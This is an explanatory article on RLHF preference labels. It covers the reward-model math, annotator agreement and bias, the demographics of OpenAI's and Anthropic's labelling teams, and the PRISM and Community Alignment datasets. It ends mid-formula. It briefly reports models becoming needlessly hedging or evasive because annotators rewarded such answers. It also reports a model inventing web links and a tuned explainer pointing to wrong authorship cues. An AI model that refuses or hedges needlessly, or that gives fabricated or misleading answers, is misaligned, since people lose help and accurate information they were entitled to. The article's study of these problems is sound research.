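# The quality of human preference labels for language models: who the annotators are, why they disagree, and how fatigue, false beliefs and memory affect their choices

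## How a person's choice between two answers becomes training data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on enormous collections of existing writing, after which it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. To get that behaviour, many developers show people two or more answers from the model, ask which is better, and use the choices for further training. These people are called annotators, each recorded choice is a preference label, and the training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the roots of RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that one can learn a person's goals from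 their actions.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. To follow one comparison through them, suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model produces two answers. Answer A says a few days at most and explains that some bacterial spores survive cooking. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and says that two weeks is fine.

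### From the screen to the model

An annotator sees the question and both answers side by side. On one of Anthropic's early screens, which Lambert reproduces, the annotator marked a preference on an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Because the number of steps was even, the annotator could not mark a tie. For training, Anthropic then reduced the eight steps to two, so slight and strong preferences produced the same label, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged that answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

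*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that popularised the present form of the method, found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful. Its annotators read a task description of a sentence or two, then compared video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and a judgement typically took three to five. The mathematics has hardly changed since then, although comparing two long answers about food safety is a rather different job.

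One label cannot train a language model directly on the millions of answers that no annotator will ever see. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, $r$. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator will choose A is 0.69.

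Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible over the whole collection of labels. For each label the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the annotator picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37; if the annotator picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Each label shifts the two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to that choice, which is 0.31 for A, the expected choice, and 0.69 for B. A careless click that contradicts the scores on an easy case therefore changes them more than a careful click that confirms them.

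If 69 out of a hundred annotators pick A from the same pair, the total loss is smallest when A scores ln(69/31) higher than B, which is again about 0.8. If 90 of them pick B because they too believe that rice keeps for two weeks, the loss is smallest when B scores ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than A. The formula takes into account only which answer the annotators chose, so the scores fit their choices even when those choices rest on a false belief.

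The formula also assumes that everyone judges answers on the same scale of quality. If half the annotators strongly want short answers and half strongly want thorough ones, the fitted gap between a short and a thorough answer is zero, as it would be if nobody cared. And if 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to a third answer C, the model predicts that 83% prefer A to C, even if they don't. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the single shared reward as a strong restriction, since preferences may vary between annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons into one score is already a decision about how to weigh them against each other, and that the result is not a neutral "human preference". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends the formula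 for the simple loss it provides, but warns that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the annotators' expertise and disagreement about values.

With the reward model in hand, the developer returns to the language model. It generates answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, the algorithm maximises the average of

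$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_0$ the language model before this stage and $\pi$ the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Developers include it because the reward model's scores deserve most trust on answers resembling those that annotators compared. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities, which leaves the assumption of a single scale in place.

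*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows all the steps at a small scale. Researchers collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, who chose between two explanations of whether a human or an AI had written a given text. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these choices, then used them to score eight candidate explanations per text from a language model. In 550 new trials, people preferred the trained model's explanations to untrained ones 62.2% of the time. However, the training loss included only people's approval, and the trained model often pointed to signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written.

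Commercial developers repeat this process several times because labels are most useful when annotators judge answers from a recent version of the model being trained. Lambert writes that a data vendor typically delivers weekly batches over six weeks, that a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and that developers discard much of the early data because of its poor quality.

### Agreement between annotators

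Nobody can look up the true score of an answer, so researchers usually judge the quality of preference labels by whether annotators agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the usual correction, Cohen's kappa:

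$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers and its hired annotators agreed about 63% of the time. On balanced two-way choices $P_e$ is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.13 divided by 0.5, or 0.26. This is "fair" agreement by a common convention, though James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

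Agreement of 63% does not establish how accurate annotators are. If every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently, two people would agree on 63% of pairs whether each was right or wrong about 75% of the time. Kappa does not solve this problem, because it corrects for coincidental agreement, and annotators can also agree because they share a habit. Two annotators who ignore content and independently pick the longer answer in 80% of cases agree 68% of the time. If the longer answer appears equally often on the left and right, and the researcher records "left" or "right", kappa is 0.36, higher than in the Anthropic example. If the researcher records "longer" or "shorter", kappa is zero.

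### Random error and shared bias

Random error consists of mistakes that differ from person to person, such as a slip of the mouse, a skipped line or a bad guess. A shared bias is an error that many annotators make in the same direction. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random error but does very little to correct a shared bias.

The arithmetic for random error goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Five independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time, and twenty-five of them do so about 98% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original theorem's conditions as two options, equally competent voters who are more often right than wrong, and independence between voters. Independence is the easiest condition to break. If all five annotators hold the same false belief about rice, the majority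 will be wrong, and recruiting another five hundred who hold it will not correct the error.

Most real cases lie in between, and a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers them: as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that some shared circumstance makes the voters more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but a popular misconception cuts that to 30% on the tenth. A single annotator is still right about 70% of the time overall, so spot checks of accuracy would show nothing unusual. A majority of five is wrong on 18% of questions, compared with 30% for one annotator, but the error rate levels off at about 10% as more annotators are added. On the affected questions, voting raises the error rate from 70% for one annotator to 84% for a majority of five and nearly 100% for a very large crowd.

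A related formula counts how many independent people a group is worth. If the biases of $k$ judges have a correlation of ρ with each other, then according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026) they remove bias as well as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1. If their random errors are independent, those still average down to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the group's verdicts become steadier and hardly less biased.

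Developers often pay for only one label per comparison, so annotators rarely vote on the same pair of answers. The pooling happens inside the reward model, which fits thousands of single labels on similar answers at once. As with a vote, this can average out independent errors but not errors that many annotators share. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of a choice at 95%. This is a sensible precaution against slips, which happen even on obvious cases, but it doesn't address shared errors. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels have since measured how much damage wrong labels do in training.

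### The list of 2023

The best-known account of what can go wrong with annotators is a 2023 survey of RLHF by Casper and colleagues. They list unrepresentative selection of annotators, harmful opinions, possible deliberate poisoning of the data, and mistakes from limited time, attention or care. They also note that payment per item rewards cutting corners. In a single sentence, they add that "cognitive biases, common misconceptions, and false memories" can affect the quality of labels. They warn that workers increasingly use chatbots to do these jobs, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

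The evidence behind these items is uneven. For selection, the survey cites figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own annotators. It also gives an example of correlated error from actual preference data, in which Anthropic's annotators, asked to favour harmless answers, tended to reward evasive ones. For false memories, it cites one article, which is about shared false memories in popular culture and doesn't involve annotators. Part of the evidence for poor attention is a study of psychology questionnaires on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The evidence on chatbots comes from workers paid to write summaries, not to compare answers. All of these are plausible reasons to worry about preference labels, but in 2023 several were extrapolations from other kinds of work.

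Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a different method. They class annotators' misconceptions and false memories as tractable, in the same paragraph as boredom and haste. This grouping is hard to accept as it stands, because a second annotator who shares the first one's misconception will confirm the mistake, whereas shorter shifts or a second opinion may well reduce errors caused by fatigue. They note that errors can correlate across annotators, but they do not separate the problems they list by how correlated the resulting errors are.

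### Human labels in 2026

Human comparisons are less central than they were when the earlier survey appeared. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through published recipes. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in a single sequence of steps, and the middle step trained a reward model on human comparisons. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on rewards that can be checked automatically. For example, a program can check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without an annotator. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other fields, then merging their abilities into one model.

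Such checks exist only where a program can recognise success, which no program can do for advice, tone, style and much of what makes an answer helpful. Lambert reports that reasoning models trained heavily on checkable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF. A language model now makes some of these comparisons in place of a person. Some teams use a smaller set of human-checked comparisons to steer AI judges that label millions more. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users by occasionally showing two answers side by side in a chatbot. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods for collecting it.

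AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between them is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. The claim about AI labels has good support. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine language models was right on 72.0% of test items. A calculation that assumed independent errors, and allowed for some items being harder than others, had predicted about 94%. Even on the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In Lambert's rule, "low bias" means lower than in AI labels, so it gives little indication of how much bias human labels contain.

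## The first labelling teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

The amount of bias in human labels depends partly on who gives them. The fullest public descriptions of annotators date from spring 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on training an assistant with RLHF. Both companies used small teams. OpenAI tested candidates' judgement before hiring them, while Anthropic looked at how well people wrote and did not check whether their choices matched anyone else's.

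### OpenAI's contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling team for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

The screening had four parts. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that might upset people, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates also ranked several answers to the same prompt, which the researchers had ranked too. They wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these out of seven. Lastly, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team whose members could together cover many groups.

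The soft cutoffs for InstructGPT candidates were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and on rankings, and six out of seven for writing. The 75% cutoff was fairly high, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Annotators then received training, detailed written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered questions. When they labelled InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations of the model, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

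The instructions also told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. If they are right, the instructions gave the annotators a shared bias, and new annotators following the same instructions would have had it too.

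For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so one annotator's preferences could determine all 36 labels for a prompt.

Nineteen of the 40 annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave their nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Casper and colleagues put the combined Filipino and Bangladeshi share at "roughly 50%", but the percentages fit eight of the 18 people who answered the question, or 44%. Depending on the nationalities of those who did not answer, the share across the whole team could be anywhere from 20% to 75%. Nine of the 19 respondents were aged 25 to 34, five were younger, and none was 65 or over. Seventeen had a university degree.

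OpenAI's workforce also changed from project to project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a survey of 21 annotators, who were more likely to be white and American. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, OpenAI used 56 contractors, five of whom provided around half the data. Two randomly chosen items from that data are at least as likely to come from the same person as if 18 people had shared the work equally.

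### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic started on Mechanical Turk, where it invited US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 of these workers soon accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the people who wrote with sophistication and variety. These workers and recruits from Upwork formed a "select" group of around 30, which the researchers contacted daily. A second, larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into harmful answers.

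Anthropic's annotators talked to the model using prompts they wrote themselves. At each turn they saw two answers and chose one to continue with. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in red-teaming the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of filtering.

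Averaging labels from many annotators can cancel out random errors, but not errors the annotators share. These annotators often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although the longer instructions warned that the model made up websites and that links were highly suspect.

The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic released it publicly, and other researchers have trained models on altered versions of its labels.

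Bai and colleagues found little support for their conjecture that people who wrote well would also judge well. When annotators reviewed each other's conversations, how well a person reviewed was a poor guide to the quality of that person's own conversations. The reviews also showed that filtering strictly on agreement would have removed some of the people who set the model the hardest tasks. Annotators who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because the choice between two answers was harder in those conversations.

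The often-quoted figure that 68% of Anthropic's annotators were white comes from a survey answered by 28 select workers, 19 of whom were white. In the larger group, 94 of 115 respondents (82%) were white, which brings the share across both groups to 79% of 143. Casper and colleagues describe the larger group as the population from which Anthropic hired, but its members also gave labels. None of the 28 select workers was over 54, and only two of the 115 people in the larger group were 65 or over.

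### What 63% agreement can mean

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this rate poor compared with OpenAI's figures. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *WebGPT*, researchers and annotators agreed 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73%.

The gap needs explaining, but the teams measured agreement differently. Anthropic's pairs came from open-ended conversations, often several turns long, while most of OpenAI's were answers to single prompts. *WebGPT* counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement, whereas Anthropic's annotators could not mark a tie. A sample of 320 leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that theirs was unrepresentative, because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower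 on it than on the full test set.

If every pair has one right answer and errors are independent, a researcher and a crowdworker who are each right about 75.5% of the time would agree on 63% of pairs, since $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 = 0.63$. They would agree at about the same rate if the researcher were right 90% of the time and the crowdworker 66%, or if the researcher were always right and the crowdworker were right 63% of the time.

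Two annotators can also agree 63% of the time when neither makes mistakes. If a user asks for comments on a short story, and one answer is blunt while the other is encouraging, two careful readers may choose differently because they want different things. They agree 63% of the time if their tastes lead them to opposite choices on 37% of pairs. Agreement is also 63% if everyone prefers the same answer on 26% of pairs and people divide evenly on the rest.

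If annotators make independent errors and are right 75.5% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 90% of the time. If they differ only in taste, there is no error to correct, but extra votes give a better estimate of how many people hold each preference. The agreement rate fits either explanation, or any mixture of the two. Showing the same person the same pair twice is one way to distinguish them. Someone with stable tastes would make the same choice every time, while someone making independent errors at the rate above would do so only 63% of the time.

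Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers only slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If random error were the only cause of disagreement, a model that averaged it out perfectly would match the researchers 75.5% of the time. The small improvement suggests that the two groups also differed in some consistent way, although imperfect learning by the model would give the same result.

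### Selection for agreement with researchers

OpenAI's screening was a sensible way to exclude careless candidates, since someone who guesses between two options agrees with the researchers only half the time. But a careful candidate with different tastes may also score badly. Casper and colleagues call OpenAI's procedure "a clear selection effect".

A made-up example shows how such screening can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose 40% of pairs are matters of taste. On these pairs, 60% of candidates share the researchers' preferences and the other 40% have the opposite ones. Every candidate clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. On a long test, candidates who share the researchers' tastes match them on 90% of pairs, and the others match them on 58%. A cutoff of 75% removes the second group.

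Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators then rises from 70% to 82%, even though the remaining annotators make as many slips as before. On the pairs that depend on taste, the share of labels favouring the researchers' choice rises from 58% to 90%. The gap between the two scores, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, grows from 0.3 to 2.2, so the reward model now scores one response much higher than the other, where before it scored them almost equally.

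It is unclear whether OpenAI's screening raised agreement. The company also hired annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed it. Screening may not have caused this difference, because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random. Still, the result makes the higher agreement at OpenAI than at Anthropic weak evidence that selection helps.

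The unscreened annotators also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. Ouyang and colleagues then divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the omitted group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The annotators were therefore largely interchangeable for predicting choices. But they all came through the same two vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the team did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by the model.

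### Whose opinions the tuned models match

If annotators' opinions do get into a model, they might show up in its answers to political and social questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only on internet text, and others had been trained further with human feedback. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

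Their score for a question with $N$ ordered options is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options in order. A model that always picks the first, most popular option has $W = 1$ and scores 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly has $W = 0.5$ and scores 0.83, despite having no leaning at all. Differences between groups for the same model are therefore more informative than its overall score.

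These are some of the scores that Santurkar and colleagues report:

| US group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
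| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model matched liberals and very conservative people about equally well. The tuned model matched liberals better than very conservative people, by 0.06, and it matched high earners better than low earners, the reverse of the base model. But the tuned model scored lower than the base model for every group in the table, including liberals. It often put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Democrats disagree with each other, so the model can score low even for a group whose majority view it matches.

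Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the young, educated annotators in the InstructGPT survey. They warn that this doesn't identify the cause, because OpenAI never published the datasets or annotators behind its production models. The survey is also thin evidence, since it had only 19 respondents, many of them from outside the United States, and did not cover politics, religion or income. Annotators' ages can't fully explain why the tuned models matched older Americans poorly. Nobody over 64 answered the survey, but the base models, which had no annotators, matched older Americans poorly too.

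The researchers' instructions, the selection of annotators and the prompts from OpenAI's customers could all have contributed to the shift. AI21's tuned model also moved somewhat towards liberals, but it still matched moderates and low earners best. Training on human feedback therefore does not always produce a change as large as OpenAI's. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on labels from people with different opinions, keeping everything else the same.

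Later studies found similar leanings in other models but did not establish the cause. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Chalkidis and Brandl in which Meta's Llama models were closer to liberal and pro-EU positions than to conservative or Eurosceptic ones. According to Chalkidis, a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues found that the views of tuned models resemble those of technology company owners and highly skilled employees. Developers' influence would explain that resemblance at least as well as annotators' influence.

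### Disclosure since 2022

Such questions have become harder to investigate. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies an average of about 41 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by five. The index covers much more than annotators, although its criteria include the instructions that companies give to data workers. Some of the fall in the average may come from new criteria and newly assessed companies, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had previously published.

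Chalkidis examined how companies describe their preference data in public documents for six model families, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. After the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI published nothing more about how it hired or selected annotators. Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing the better of several outputs, but it did not describe the workers. Meta described a screening process for Llama 2 annotators but did not give their number or demographics, or make clear whether the process applied to those who compared answers. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects for Gemini, but did not say whether these included preference labels. Chalkidis found no information about how annotators were selected for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen.

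Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI feedback. In their documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they used human labels in training. The only demographic figures for annotators across the six families are the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022, although separate research projects have since released preference data from people in many countries.

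## PRISM and Community Alignment: preference data from many countries

Anthropic's public preference data pair each chosen answer with a rejected one but do not identify who made the choice. Two later datasets link each choice to the annotator who made it. PRISM, which a team led from the University of Oxford released in 2024, covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, covers 3,603 annotators in five countries. Researchers can use such data to check whether people from different groups want different answers, and whether training on choices from a different mix of people changes the model.

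### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. For Britain and the United States, they sought samples of at least 300 people that matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Outside these two countries, Prolific has far more workers in Europe and North America than elsewhere, so they ran 33 country studies and set quotas to give each region a similar number of places. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

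Participants in PRISM first completed a survey about their background, their experience with chatbots, their values and how they wanted a model to behave. Each then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two replies at each turn.

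Unlike OpenAI's annotators, PRISM's participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The slider also records how much better one reply seemed than another, which the labels "chosen" and "rejected" do not. But two people who like a reply equally may score it differently, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the same person may use the scale unevenly.

PRISM contains 68,371 rated replies from 8,011 conversations. Its participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. They also do paid tasks online, and 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. The researchers told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, so the dataset is a poor guide to how people judge long answers.

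### Differences between groups and between individuals

Kirk and colleagues first sorted people's opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic, controlling for the type of conversation. Of the coefficients, 11% were significant at the 1% level. Chance would produce about 1%, so background helps predict topic, but most of the possible links between groups and topics were not significant. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

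People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. In 84% of the small clusters of similar messages, the participants were at least as mixed as in a random draw. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Participants who asked the same thing still preferred different replies.

Participants disagreed much more about the importance of a chatbot reflecting their values than about the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Value alignment had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Some people want a chatbot that shares their values, while others do not care or would rather it didn't.

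The ranking of the 21 models changed with the group rating them. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because the ranking also varies between random samples of participants. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, more than twice the number of labelers on OpenAI's whole InstructGPT team, and found support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models.

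How well a model did also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Two pools of annotators with identical tastes could therefore produce different labels if they chose to write prompts about different subjects.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated having a panel choose one model for everybody. They took the model each panel rated highest on average and measured how well it suited other people. Panels of ten made poor choices more often than panels of 100. In the US data, panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than representative samples did. Panels of 100 white participants chose better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for non-white participants.

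However, even a perfectly representative panel that chose a single model would have imposed it on a majority who preferred another of the models they were shown. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three other models picked at random, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### When the candidate answers are alike

PRISM's participants could choose only among the replies they received. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, found that this restriction hides a good deal of disagreement.

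The Community Alignment researchers first surveyed 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, with four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them. The fourth was the normal output of Meta's Llama 3.3.

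The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. On each dimension, a choice scored 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 1 for a secular or self-expression one. A person's position was the average score of their choices.

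Average positions were near the middle in all five countries, but each country had many people in every corner of the map. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model score the answers. In English, nearly all the answers scored in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

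Part of the spread among people is noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts on each of these two dimensions, and the main analysis left out every case where they picked Llama's normal answer. Someone choosing at random among the three prepared answers on seven prompts would have a 25% chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7. The models' scores were averages over all the relevant prompts, which alone would make them cluster more tightly. But noise would scatter scores around the middle, so it cannot explain why 21 models all landed on the same side.

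Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose each answer from a model has a 4% chance of mentioning faith, independently of the others. A set of four then contains at least one such answer with probability

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$$

In the experiments, sets of four independent answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. In the 85% of sets without a traditional answer, religious and secular annotators alike must choose among secular answers. Their labels may show who likes shorter replies, but they contain no information about faith, and adding more annotators from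 more countries would not change that.

Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers together and to make them represent diverse values. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular first answer makes a religious second one more likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. If answers were generated separately, each with a 4% chance of mentioning faith, it would take 23 of them to give a 60% chance of including one that does.

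Community Alignment tested whether a wider choice of answers helps in training by preparing three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's prompts: independent answers from Llama, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and groups of four answers that Llama wrote together. GPT-4o then labelled the pairs, always choosing the answer closer to one given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on Llama's independent answers or on PRISM's replies left models little better than the originals at expressing that value, with win rates close to 50%. Fine-tuning on the answers written together raised win rates to around 70–90%.

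The labels in this test came from a simulated annotator with one consistent goal, and the same GPT-4o judge scored the results. Real annotators also care about accuracy and style, so the gains from their labels would probably be smaller. Another drawback is that the method deliberately produces answers the model in training would seldom give. A religious answer that a model wrote only to add variety may be stilted, and annotators might reject it for that reason.

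Community Alignment combines the two approaches. On the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three answers written together and one normal Llama answer. They produced 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and explained 44% of their choices in their own words. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

The median Community Alignment annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM and Anthropic's data have one annotator per prompt. This overlap lets researchers compare people's choices on the same prompt instead of inferring differences from conversations on different subjects. The full pool is not a balanced sample, but Zhang and colleagues also provide subsets, totalling 2,215 annotators, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within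 each country.

### A lottery among PRISM's annotators

Citizens' assemblies often select members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the members resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this procedure to PRISM. They set quotas to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Many panels could meet these quotas, so their algorithm chose the lottery that made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The quotas covered each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 but the wrong number of women over 65.

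The largest feasible panel had 145 members. In the "Hard Panel" condition, Sana and colleagues drew one such panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. In the "Soft Panel" condition they kept all 1,394 annotators and weighted each by their chance of selection. The training loss was

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

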